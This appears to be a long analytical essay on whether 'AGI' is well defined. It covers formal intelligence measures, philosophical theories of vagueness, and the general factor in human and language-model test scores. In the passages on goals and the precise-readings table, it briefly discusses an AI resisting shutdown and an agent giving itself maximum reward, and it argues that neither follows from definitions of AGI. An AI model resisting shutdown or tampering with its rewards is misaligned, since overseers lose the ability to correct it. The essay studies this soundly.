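Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. For any agent, some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes the alternative. We therefore can't show that a ranking holds on every machine by finding an agent that does better than another in every environment.

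A defender can reply that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural, but nobody has defined which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify them by how easily machines can simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring a short interpreter for some standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard. Averaging over all machines does not remove the choice either, because *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that this produces the same class of weightings as choosing a single machine.

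Still, ordinary choices of machine may give reasonable results. Legg and Joel Veness built a practical test that samples programs from a very simple language (*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, 2011). They called the measure's dependence on the machine perhaps its "most worrying potential problem", but minor changes to their machine left the results qualitatively the same. This is mildly reassuring, though they tested only one machine and small variations on it.

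Another approach is to choose a reference machine explicitly and accept that the results depend on it. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses a language model as the reference machine, so a pattern counts as simple if a short phrase in ordinary language conveys it. For example, the sequence "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" is simple because it lists Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. A program in a minimal programming language would have to include the geography. Hernández-Orallo estimated the difficulty of such questions with a fairly small model, and twelve language models did worse as the estimated difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. This approach can therefore produce a useful measure, but it is relative to human culture and covers completing sequences rather than achieving goals in the world.

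Legg and Hutter now use their formula loosely. They co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what may follow AGI, which describes its use of the score as "not literal". The report treats intelligence as a continuum, so it does not need an exact threshold. It defines AGI in words, using the Competent level of Morris and colleagues' grid, and suggests that one could restrict the formula to tasks of "current and future human interest". That would make the score more relevant to risk, because the dangers people worry about would arise in this world, not in an average of all computable ones. But someone would have to decide which tasks interest humans, and the verbal definitions left much the same question open.

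### Chollet's measure of learning

Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency in learning also has a formula, which he set out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each task contributes roughly

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the formula averages this over the tasks, allowing for the different ways in which training might go. Priors are the part of the task's shortest solution that the system already contained at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that is still missing after training, even for someone who has the original system and the simplest program that did perfectly on the training examples. All three are relative to the length of the shortest solution.

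For example, suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both began with priors of 0.1. The first needed 0.2 of experience, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second needed 0.5, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. On that task, the first system counts as twice as intelligent.

Chollet's measure and universal intelligence can give opposite results. Legg and Hutter accept that an impossibly large table of ready-made answers, covering almost every situation, would be highly intelligent by their definition because it would succeed almost everywhere. Chollet's formula would give it a very low score because it would have almost nothing left to learn. Legg and Hutter's answer seems better for judging danger, since a machine that can already do something harmful does not need to learn how. But learning matters a great deal when a machine meets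 situations its developers never prepared it for.

Before Chollet's formula gives a number, somebody must choose:

- which tasks count, and how much each is worth
- how much skill is enough to solve each task
- which courses of training are possible, and how likely each one is
- which reference machine to use for measuring the length of programs.

Chollet calls the task values and skill thresholds subjective, and he doesn't claim to offer the "one true" definition. Someone who wants to measure human-like intelligence, for instance, would give no value to tasks irrelevant to human experience. The formula also relies on the shortest possible programs, so it has the same problems as universal intelligence with calculation and the choice of machine.

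Chollet's ARC tests do not avoid these choices. Hernández-Orallo notes that the mathematics "plays no operative role" in them, because people designed most of the puzzles by hand and judged their difficulty by human performance. A score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore a result on a test inspired by the definition, not a value of the formula.

In Chollet's scheme, the intelligent system is the procedure that trains a neural network, and the trained network is its product. Genewein and colleagues similarly say that AIXI should be compared with a language model's architecture and training algorithm, not with the trained model. But people who ask whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI usually mean the trained model, because that is what they can use.

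### Is AGI relative and undecidable?

*The Relativity of AGI* rejects "human-level" as a definition and proposes a set of axioms instead. Under these axioms, a system can be AGI only relative to a set of tasks, how likely each task is to come up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as time and computing power. It must also satisfy nine conditions. The five core conditions are that it succeeds at most of the tasks, learns new ones quickly, benefits from earlier ones, combines its abilities, and copes with small changes to a task. The other four are that it carries out high-level goals without reprogramming, uses tools well, judges its own chances of success accurately, and keeps to any constraints.

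The paper then tries to prove that AGI is relative, fragile and impossible to certify, but most of its theorems are weaker than its summaries of them. To show that AGI status depends on the mix of tasks, it compares a mix of just one task the system does well with a mix of just one task the system does badly, and sets the pass marks between its scores on the two. This shows that the mix can matter, but not that two reasonable samples of human work would lead to different conclusions about whether a system is AGI.

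The paper also says that arbitrarily small changes in the mix can destroy a system's status as AGI. But if the definition lets a system fail 5% of the time, the theorem's change to the mix must give more than 5% of it to a task the system can't do, which is not arbitrarily small. A related proof about robustness works only if the definition allows no failures. Another theorem, "No Distribution-Independent AGI", proves that a system's lowest average over all possible mixes equals its score on its worst task. So a system that did well enough on every task would pass whatever the mix, which is a very demanding but meaningful standard.

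According to a further theorem, no finite series of tests can settle whether a system is AGI for every possible mix of tasks. The last step of the proof does not follow, although tests do struggle with borderline cases. The proof compares a mix of only tasks the system can do with one that also contains a task it fails. If the failed task made up 6% of the second mix, a random sample of 100 tasks would include it at least once about 99.8% of the time, so a tester would almost certainly notice the failure.

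The claim that AGI is undecidable relies on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. Under this theorem, no program can correctly decide for every possible program whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Relativity of AGI* infers that no procedure can reliably certify AGI, even if the system is checking itself, and that plans for self-improvement that depend on such checks are "ill-posed". However, Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, while the paper's agents have fixed budgets. With a finite list of tasks and a time limit, an evaluator could in principle run the system on all of them. Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for every program. Researchers might still prove something about one particular system, or gather strong evidence without a proof.

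Good's intelligence explosion does not require this kind of certificate. A machine that redesigns itself could, like human engineers, test whether the new version performs better, and the paper accepts that systems can improve this way.

A forecast such as "AGI by 2030" is incomplete until the forecaster specifies the tasks, the pass mark and the resources, but it is meaningful once they do. Safety claims need the same detail, because a model that behaves well on the requests a company tests may still behave badly on the different requests that users send.

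### What the definitions assume about goals

Legg and Hutter's formula has no separate symbol for a goal. The goal is "implicit in the environment", because each environment comes with its own rewards. A high score means that an agent is very good at earning whatever rewards there are, but we can't infer from it what the agent would pursue if there were none. Legg and Hutter grant that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that provides the rewards, and that an agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum.

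The formula assumes that an intelligent agent tries to earn the rewards. Leike and Hutter mention a twin of AIXI that tries to get as little reward as possible. It would have the lowest score, even though scoring that low is as hard as scoring very high. A highly capable machine that pursued something other than the rewards could also do badly, so a low score does not prove a lack of ability. A high score is evidence that a system pursues the goals it is given. As with OpenAI's charter, this is some evidence of goal-directedness but not of goals that clash with human ones.

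The goal can also change while the rest of the mathematics stays the same. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's rewards with a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible course of events. It shows that a best policy still exists for a wide range of utility functions, if they meet a technical condition. The same ideal reasoner could therefore serve very different ends, as we would expect from the orthogonality thesis. But nobody can build this agent, and the result doesn't show which goals training is likely to produce in a real system. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) leaves out goals and measures the computing capacity that makes achieving them possible.

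By contrast, *The Relativity of AGI* includes good behaviour in its definition. One of its nine conditions is that the system rarely breaks its constraints, which can include safety rules. If they do, a machine that often broke the safety rules on the chosen tasks would not be AGI, however capable it was. The prediction that AGI will often break them would then be false by definition, but people could still have the same worry about a very capable machine under another name.

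## When an imprecise term can still support a claim

Whether an imprecise term can support a claim depends on the kind of imprecision and on the claim. The objection's second premise, that confident claims about a thing's goals and behaviour need a definition that fixes the relevant properties, is too strong, because people know a great deal about things they can't define. Some claims do need such a definition, such as the prediction that AGI will often break safety rules.

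### Ambiguous, vague and contested words

A word is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings. "Child", for example, can mean someone's offspring of any age or a young person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* shows how mixing the two meanings produces a bad argument: no child should work, every person is somebody's child, so nobody should work. Speakers can easily resolve ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend.

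A word is vague if it has borderline cases. A man who is 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him more carefully won't settle the question. Defining the word precisely doesn't help much either. Someone who uses "child" for everybody under 18 is adopting a rule for a special purpose, since the ordinary word has no such cut-off.

The philosopher Kit Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, uses an invented example to distinguish vagueness from ambiguity. Suppose the only rules for "nice" numbers are that every number above 15 is nice and every number below 13 is not. "Nice" is then vague because it has too little meaning to settle whether 13, 14 and 15 are nice. If "nice" instead had two complete definitions, "above 15" and "above 14", it would have too much meaning and be ambiguous.

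Gallie (1956) points out in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that people who argue over whether a picture is an oil painting normally agree on what an oil painting is, whereas people who argue over whether it is a work of art may not agree on what art is, and may keep arguing after they notice this. He called concepts like art essentially contested. He thought that no argument could end these disputes, but that both sides could have "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence".

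Democracy is one of W. B. Gallie's examples of an essentially contested concept. People use the word as praise for something with several parts, which they rank differently. Some put the majority's power to remove a government first, while others care more about equal access to office or about citizens taking part in politics all the time. Nobody can foresee what democracy will require in new circumstances. Each side also knows that others use the word differently, and has some idea why.

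All of this could be true of people who were confused and talking about different things. To rule that out, Gallie added that the rival users must all accept the authority of some original example, and that their rivalry must plausibly help develop what was good in it. For democracy, the example is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. Many different movements say the French Revolution inspired them.

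"AGI" is ambiguous because it can be defined by performance, paid work, learning or an inner life. Most of its definitions are also vague, since phrases such as "most cognitive tasks" have no exact boundary. It is less clear that AGI is essentially contested. Aguilera Briones thinks it partly fits that description, because "intelligence" is a term of praise for something with many parts, and people who use the term differently know that others dispute their use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues similarly compare intelligence to health and well-being, which involve judgements about what is desirable. But Aguilera Briones leaves open whether the rival uses share an original example. The human mind is the obvious candidate, though Goldfeder and colleagues deny that it is general at all.

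Even a partial fit is reason to doubt that better test results will settle the definition, but it is no reason to give up on predictions. For example, two people who will never agree on what democracy is can both have good reason to predict that a particular country will hold an election next year.

### The Socratic fallacy

The demand that people define a term before making claims with it goes back at least to Plato. In the *Hippias Major*, Socrates recalls praising parts of some speeches as beautiful and criticising others as ugly. A questioner asked how he could know which were which if he couldn't say what beauty is. Socrates had no answer and left angry with himself.

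In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach gave the name "Socratic fallacy" to the assumption that we must be able to define a term before we can know anything about the things it describes. "We know heaps of things without being able to define the terms", he wrote, and a set of examples may be more useful than a formal definition. People can start from agreed examples and look for a criterion that fits them, or start from an agreed criterion and use it to judge new examples.

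In *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, Wolfsdorf argues that Plato's Socrates did hold the view Geach attacked, at least about virtue and related matters. Wolfsdorf separates two principles in that view: a person who doesn't know what beauty is can't know whether any particular thing is beautiful, and can't know anything important about beauty either. The objection to claims about AGI's goals is like the second principle, because it says that we can't know whether AGI would have goals if we don't know what AGI is.

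Both are hard to believe as general principles. Biologists have no agreed definition of life, and H. G. Wells complained in 1908 that "every species is vague", but biologists still know that bacteria reproduce and that lions eat zebras. Nobody needs a definition of "game" to know that chess is one, or that people often play games for fun.

Prior (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, calls the supposed fallacy an innocent consequence of Plato's theory of knowledge. This defence has some force, because Socrates seems to have a very demanding idea of knowledge. As Wolfsdorf notes, he firmly believes in the *Crito* that escaping from prison would be unjust, but he does not claim to know it. However, the defence does not support the objection about AGI, because that objection is about whether people may be confident, and on this reading Socrates was confident without a definition.

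In *What is AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, lists "AGI is ill-defined, so you can't really say much about it" among the objections its staff heard most often. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* answers with historical examples. Mathematicians had no proper modern definition of "number" until the twentieth century. Engineers don't seem to have been held back much by the lack of a definition of "self-driving car". People have talked about self-driving cars since the 1930s without settling whether the phrase covers a car that follows a buried cable, or one that crossed the United States in 1995 and drove itself for 98.2% of the trip.

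These examples are better evidence about building things than about predicting them. The engineers could measure how often their cars crashed or got stuck, whatever they called the cars. Mathematicians could check their beliefs about numbers in general against plenty of particular numbers. But nobody can yet check a prediction about AGI against a system that everyone accepts as AGI.

Geach himself thought that a discussion is "bound to be abortive" if people agree on neither examples nor a criterion, because they can't tell whether they mean the same thing. "AGI" is closer to this situation than "number" or "game". People agree that Deep Blue was not AGI, and most take human beings as their model, but they do not agree on any AI system that qualifies.

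### Claims that turn on the point left open

Some scholars whom Wolfsdorf criticises think Socrates believed that people need a definition to judge hard cases, or to judge in general, but not to recognise easy ones. This is a sensible view of definitions, though Wolfsdorf may be right that Plato didn't mean it. Anyone can tell that a newborn baby is a child, but a bus company that lets children travel free needs a cut-off age, because its drivers will meet passengers of 15 and 17.

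The objection to "AGI" is strongest for claims like the bus company's. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the concept is too ill-defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically". She is right about the bare claim that a new model is AGI, because researchers can't test it until somebody says what would count against it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues similarly complain that AI researchers who leave their goals or concepts unclear tend to design poor experiments and make claims that nobody can refute.

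The precision people need also depends on what they are doing. Aguilera Briones notes that a contract or regulation that takes effect when AGI arrives needs a definition that leads independent judges to the same answer. People who only want a shared vocabulary can tolerate more vagueness. A definition meant to trigger protective measures early can reasonably produce some false alarms, which would be unacceptable in a contract.

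Yudkowsky and Soares take the defence of imprecision furthest. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they compare intelligence to a forest fire, which burns people whether or not they understand the chemistry. They add that over thirty years, humans won 77 Nobel Prizes in chemistry and chimpanzees won none, so the word "intelligence" clearly describes something. All this is true, and it shows that the lack of a definition does not make anybody safer. But people fear forest fires because they have seen what fires do, and the comparison provides no similar evidence about what a very intelligent machine would want.

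### The precise-readings test

Fine's theory of vagueness, an approach philosophers call supervaluationism, can be used to separate claims that need a definition from those that don't. A precise reading is one exact definition that an imprecise term could reasonably have. Roughly, Fine holds that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every precise reading, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. With the vague rules for "nice" numbers, "20 is nice" is true, "10 is nice" is false and "14 is nice" is neither. Ambiguous sentences work similarly.

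As a practical test, a claim about AGI is safe to make if it holds on every reasonable precise reading of "AGI". Evidence about the systems that meet each definition counts, so the claim does not have to follow from the definition alone. If a claim holds only on some readings, the speaker has to say which one they mean.

The table applies the test to five claims under four definitions of AGI. The definitions are not all fully precise, but they differ enough to show which claims depend on the definition chosen. Each cell shows how far the definition alone supports the claim, without evidence about how real systems behave.

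| Claim | Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | OpenAI's charter | ARC Prize | Pennachin and Goertzel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that can only play chess is not AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Holds on all four |
| AGI could do much office work | Yes | Yes | Yes, once it has learned how | Unclear, since they set no standard of skill | Holds on three |
| AGI will automate much office work | Only if people use it | Only if people use it | Only if people use it | Unclear | Needs a further premise |
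| AGI will have long-term goals of its own | Not implied | Not implied | Not implied | Perhaps | Holds on one at most |
| AGI will resist shutdown | Not implied | Not implied | Not implied | Not implied | Needs a further premise |

One of the two claims about office work is about what AGI can do, and the other is about what will happen. A system might be able to do an accountant's job and still cost more than the accountant. The law might also forbid its use, or clients might refuse to deal with it. A forecaster therefore needs a premise about costs and choices, whichever definition of AGI they prefer.

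The claim about long-term goals does depend on the definition. Pennachin and Goertzel define AGI as having worries, so it presumably cares how things turn out, though perhaps not very far ahead. The other definitions require abilities, with or without autonomy. Aguilera Briones rates DeepMind's grid highly for clarity about the role of autonomy, because the grid treats autonomy as a separate scale. Chollet's definition gets a middle rating because readers have to infer what role autonomy plays.

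The words "of its own" matter as well. Keep the Future Human describes "full AGI" as doing everything that the most capable people do with their minds, "autonomously and with no needed help or oversight". That includes managing complex projects, so full AGI would have to pursue long-term goals that somebody gave it, but it would not need goals of its own. A writer who says only that AGI "will have long-term goals" may therefore persuade readers that it will pursue the goals it is given, which is fairly safe, and then rely on the much more doubtful claim that it will have goals of its own.

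None of the definitions implies that AGI will resist shutdown. Even a system with long-term goals would resist only if it realised that shutdown would interfere with them, had some way of preventing it, and had no stronger reason to accept it, such as a goal of doing what its operators ask. The instrumental convergence thesis provides part of the argument that AGI would resist, but it applies to agents with goals, not to everything that meets a definition of AGI.

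Asking for a definition of AGI is therefore the wrong response to the shutdown claim. The claim would be no better supported if everyone adopted the definition in OpenAI's charter. But it would pass the test if researchers showed that any system able to meet any of these definitions would also have goals that lead it to resist shutdown, even if people never agreed on a definition.

The test can also apply to whole arguments. Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, distinguishes two ways of doing this. The more popular way is to check whether the conclusion is true on all readings whenever the premises are true on all readings. The second is to check whether the conclusion is true on each reading that makes the premises true. The second way is more useful for arguments about AGI, because their premises are seldom true on every reading. It also stops a writer from using one meaning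 of "AGI" in a premise and another in the conclusion.

### Problems with the test

The main objection to supervaluationism is that it can count a claim that something exists as true when no particular thing makes it true. Every exact definition of "child" ends childhood on some particular day, so the theory implies that childhood has a last day, even though no day is the last one on every definition. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, and supervaluationists tend to add that they don't mean there is really a sharp threshold.

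The same thing happens with AGI. If AGI arrives, each precise reading gives a first day on which it exists, so "there will be a day when AGI arrives" is true on every reading and passes the test. But the readings may give dates that are years apart, so a law that took effect on "the day AGI arrives" would have no definite start date. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have noticed the problem. In a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American, he said that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time", and that he and his interviewer would probably disagree about even the year.

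So the objection matters for claims that there will be *some* day or *some* system of a certain kind. It matters much less for claims about what any AGI would be like, such as those in the table, because those pass only if they hold for each kind of system separately. Another objection, from the philosopher Michael Tye, is that a sentence that would be true however we clarified it is still not true until we clarify it. Even if Tye is right, the practical test still works, because a listener who understands "AGI" in any of the ways on the list will believe something true.

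Deciding which readings are reasonable is harder. Fine counts only "admissible" ones, and he allows that "admissible" may itself be vague. The choice affects which claims are safe, since adding a reading can rule out claims but can't make new ones safe. If we removed Pennachin and Goertzel's reading from the table, for example, the claim that AGI could do much office work would hold on every remaining reading.

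People on both sides could abuse this freedom. Togelius considers defining AGI as a system that can solve every possible problem within a fixed time, and says the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result, makes such a system impossible. If we had to include that reading, we could say hardly anything about AGI, but none of the main definitions requires that much. Equally, a pessimist can't leave out Competent AGI just because it doesn't require autonomy. The best safeguard is to publish the list of readings, so that others can see what it leaves out.

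### Whether to keep the term

Toner thinks fuzzy concepts can be useful, as love, life and justice are. But she argues that "AGI" is now too fuzzy to be much use for describing where AI is heading, because the best systems already fall within the range of things the term could mean. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares this to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The name is a good enough direction for someone setting out from the other side of the country, but a driver who has already arrived needs to know which town to go to.

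The precise-readings test helps explain why distance mattered. In 2005, "AGI does not exist yet" was true on every reading anybody used, so people did not have to choose one. It is now true on some readings and false on others. Toner lists serious announcements of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still expect to wait a decade or more. She would date the change as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but well below human level in most ways. In 2013, MIRI leaned towards a definition based on whether AI could do economically important jobs, but it already expected to need a new one within 20 years, as AGI drew nearer.

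But when AGI was distant, a vague definition was adequate only for discussing whether it existed and roughly where research was heading, not for confident claims about what it would want. Gubrud described obedient war machines, and Pennachin and Goertzel described worrying software. Both were a long way off at the time, and the descriptions already led to opposite predictions. Toner thinks "superintelligence" is still distant enough to be a useful word. People can likewise use it to refer to something far beyond present AI, but they can't infer its goals from its distance.

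Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as the "north-star goal" of their field. They do not object to contested concepts as such, and they cite work arguing that disagreement about the meaning of privacy is healthy because it lets the concept adapt as technology changes. But they worry that a shared word can hide conflicts over values. They find at least eight meanings of "generality" alone in machine learning, from handling a wide variety of tasks to producing results that surprise people. They would rather have many specific goals, chosen with the help of more disciplines and communities.

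The obvious alternative is to define AGI better, as Morris and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues try to do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take this seriously, and they credit Morris's team with looking openly at the disagreements. The lay summary of their paper gives three reasons for rejecting it all the same:

- If the cure is to have many specific goals, the field should not have a single overarching one.
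- AGI has acquired a cultural significance that makes it harder for researchers to separate hype from reality, however well they define it.
- If researchers do want one shared goal, it should be to support and benefit people.

These are good reasons to choose other research goals, but they do not show that a well-defined version of AGI would be useless for prediction. Other people can check a forecast that specifies Competent AGI, even if Competent AGI is a poor goal.

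Aguilera Briones also wants to keep definitions, but treat them as public standards. Before adopting one, a government should ask who wrote it, who profits if a system meets it, who certifies the result and who may change the rules later. This is sensible advice for contracts and regulations, but Aguilera Briones does not extend it to research on the behaviour and risks of AI systems, which can go ahead "without the label".

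People can also drop the word for one conversation. Intelligence Explosion's *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* recommends this for any word that two people use differently, and is named after a party game in which players describe something without using the obvious words. Its example is an argument about "sound", which ends once the speakers ask separately about vibrations in the air and experiences of hearing. Someone who made the claim about shutdown without saying "AGI" would have to describe the system they had in mind, including whether it had long-term goals and where they came from.

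## Whether general intelligence is a single quantity

A phrase like "more intelligent than any human" treats intelligence as one quantity, like height. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether human intelligence is a single quantity, and researchers have recently applied the statistical methods from that debate to AI models. Both people and models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. A single score is therefore a useful summary, but it doesn't follow that a single ability produces the results.

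### The general factor in people

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, the psychologist Charles Spearman (1904) compared children's performance in different school subjects. Children who were above average in one subject tended to be above average in the others, so scores in different subjects were positively correlated. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they show no such tendency. The correlation was 0.83 between classics and French, and 0.45 even between mathematics and the ability to tell musical pitches apart.

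To summarise such results with one number per child, a statistician first converts each score into a distance above or below the average. The statistician then calculates a weighted total of each child's scores, choosing the weight for each test so that the total accounts for as much as possible of the differences between children. This method is called principal component analysis, and the total is the first principal component. Factor analysis is similar but also allows each test to measure something that no other test does. The single dimension that best summarises the scores is called the general factor, or g.

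The table shows how strongly each subject in Spearman's data correlates with g. Variance is a standard measure of how much scores differ, and squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in that subject's scores that g accounts for.

| Subject | Correlation with g | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.96 | 92% |
| French | 0.88 | 78% |
| English | 0.80 | 64% |
| Mathematics | 0.75 | 56% |
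| Pitch discrimination | 0.67 | 45% |
| Music | 0.65 | 42% |
| **Average** | | **63%** |

In modern sets of intelligence tests, g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021), and it helps predict school achievement, income and lifespan. Estimates of g do not depend much on which tests psychologists pick. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which separately designed sets of tests gave values of g that correlated above 0.95.

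Still, g describes where a person stands compared with others, but not how that person's mind works. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that finding one general factor does not imply that the brain has one module for general intelligence.

### Why the scores might correlate

Spearman's explanation was that a general mental ability contributes to performance on every test. If so, g is like temperature and the tests are like thermometers, which give similar readings because the same temperature affects them all. Van der Maas and colleagues, who make this comparison, think the theory's main weakness is that a century of research has produced no agreement about what g is. Suggestions include working memory, brain size and how fast the brain processes information.

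Another possibility is that different tests draw on some of the same mental processes, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916. Suppose that the mind has 100 small processes, that being good at one is unrelated to being good at the others, and that each test uses a random 50 of them. Two tests will then share about 25 processes, half of what each one uses, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5 even though no process is general. That is close to the average correlation between people's scores on different tests, which *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts at 0.45 to 0.50. Critics of Thomson's theory object that some very narrow tests correlate strongly with g, and that brain damage sometimes harms one specific ability. Van der Maas and colleagues are unsure how solid the evidence for these objections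 is.

Abilities may also strengthen each other as a child grows up. Better language helps a child reason, for example, and better reasoning helps the child learn language. Van der Maas and colleagues call this mutualism and model it with equations ecologists use for populations that benefit one another. Each ability in the model has its own upper limit, unrelated to the others, but the abilities still end up positively correlated. One critic objects that g seems to be stable from about age three, before the abilities have had much time to interact. Two of the theory's defenders reply that this objection has a false premise.

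Statistical analysis of the correlations between tests cannot settle the matter, because all of these theories can produce the same correlations. In the simplest case, where every ability helps every other equally, mutualism implies exactly the same pattern of scores as a single cause that affects every test equally. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* notes that Thomson's theory also produces the same patterns of correlation as factor models. Whenever all the correlations between tests are positive, the first principal component gives every test a positive weight, whatever the reason for the correlations.

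Other evidence could help, such as whether training one ability improves the others. Van der Maas and colleagues say that these effects are often weak and limited to related abilities, although mutualism requires only weak effects. They suspect that all three theories are partly right.

### The general factor in AI models

Ilić and Gignac treated language models as if they were people sitting a set of tests. They took the scores of 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-copies, which left 591. The 12 tests covered mathematics, common sense, reading comprehension and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

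These figures are higher than the usual ones for people, partly because of the tests. Many had hundreds of questions, which makes the scores more reliable, and a model doesn't get tired. But even among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also less varied than a full set of human intelligence tests, and none measured spatial ability. When people take only verbal tests, the average correlation among their scores rises to 0.55–0.60, so the narrower range of tests probably explains some of the gap.

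Ilić and Gignac expected to find four broad abilities beneath the general factor, but they found only one narrower factor, which combined reading with specialised knowledge. They call the general factor "artificial general ability" because they are not sure that it reflects intelligence. Gignac had previously proposed defining AGI as the tendency for AI systems' scores to correlate, at any level of performance. Under that definition, a group of weak models could show AGI even if none of them could do most of what people can.

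Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, tended to score higher on the general factor. The correlation was 0.54, and scores rose most sharply below about 10 billion parameters. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in another set of scores seemed to be little more than a stand-in for the models' size. When Kearns used a statistical model that treated size separately from ability, the factor disappeared and the fit improved.

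The correlations may still be real, since greater size could cause models to do better at everything. But size is not an ability, and a big network may have room for more separate skills. In the same way, a big library tends to have better sections on both gardening and law than a small one, because it has room for more books.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, finds a similar pattern with newer and harder tests. The first component accounts for about half the variance and weights benchmarks in science, coding and mathematics fairly similarly. The second component is only just distinguishable from chance. Models score highly on it if they are good at tasks such as operating a computer but relatively poor at interpreting video and solving very hard mathematics problems. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude,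 and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, so the author named it "Claudiness".

Epoch AI also compares how benchmarks rank models, and finds a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as another coding test would.

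### The effect of release dates

Correlations between AI benchmarks can be misleading because newer models tend to be better at everything. Suppose twelve models take an arithmetic test and a poetry translation test. Each cell in the table gives one model's arithmetic score, then its translation score.

| Year of release | First model | Second model | Third model | Fourth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
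| 2023 | 20, 20 | 20, 40 | 40, 20 | 40, 40 |
| 2024 | 40, 40 | 40, 60 | 60, 40 | 60, 60 |
| 2025 | 60, 60 | 60, 80 | 80, 60 | 80, 80 |

Within each year, the correlation between arithmetic and translation skill is 0. Across all twelve models, the correlation is 0.73 and a single component accounts for 86% of the variance, but only because developers improved both skills every year.

Epoch AI warns that the correlations it found tend to be higher for benchmarks that cover a wide range of release dates. Ilić and Gignac's results are less exposed to this problem, since most of their models appeared within a few months of each other. But those models varied greatly in size, which could also raise the correlations.

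Krakauer estimated how much release date affects benchmark scores, using 19 models and five benchmarks. Date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance before he removed this trend and 77% afterwards. The general factor is therefore weaker than it first appears, but most of it remains, and models that score well for their age on one benchmark tend to score well for their age on the others.

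Krakauer then looked at whether the factor had changed over time, this time using four benchmarks.

| Period | Number of models | Average correlation | Variance explained by first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He thinks that the factor was strongest when all the leading companies were improving their models in the same way, with larger models and more data, and that it weakened as they began to specialise. The last period includes the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This explanation is plausible, but four models are far too few to confirm it, and Krakauer accepts that the evidence for a second factor is only suggestive. Some of the fall may also come from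 the benchmarks. Once the best models all get nearly full marks on a test, the small remaining differences are weak evidence of which model is better, and correlations with other tests tend to drop.

A general factor could still be present if the figure were 64%. If every pair of *n* tests has a correlation of *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n* of the variance. For four tests with a correlation of 0.5, roughly the average in people, that is 62.5%. The models in Krakauer's last period are therefore about as consistent across tests as people are. Percentages from studies with different numbers of tests are hard to compare, because twelve tests with the same correlation would give only 54%.

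After removing the general factor from scores on five benchmarks, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as another sign that models specialise, gaining some abilities at the expense of others. But removing a model's overall level leaves strengths and weaknesses that must roughly cancel out. With five equally weighted benchmarks, we would expect an average of about −0.25 even if no ability came at the expense of another. His better evidence is that competition mathematics is still positively correlated with advanced science after the adjustment, as is school arithmetic with coding.

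### One ability or many investments

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

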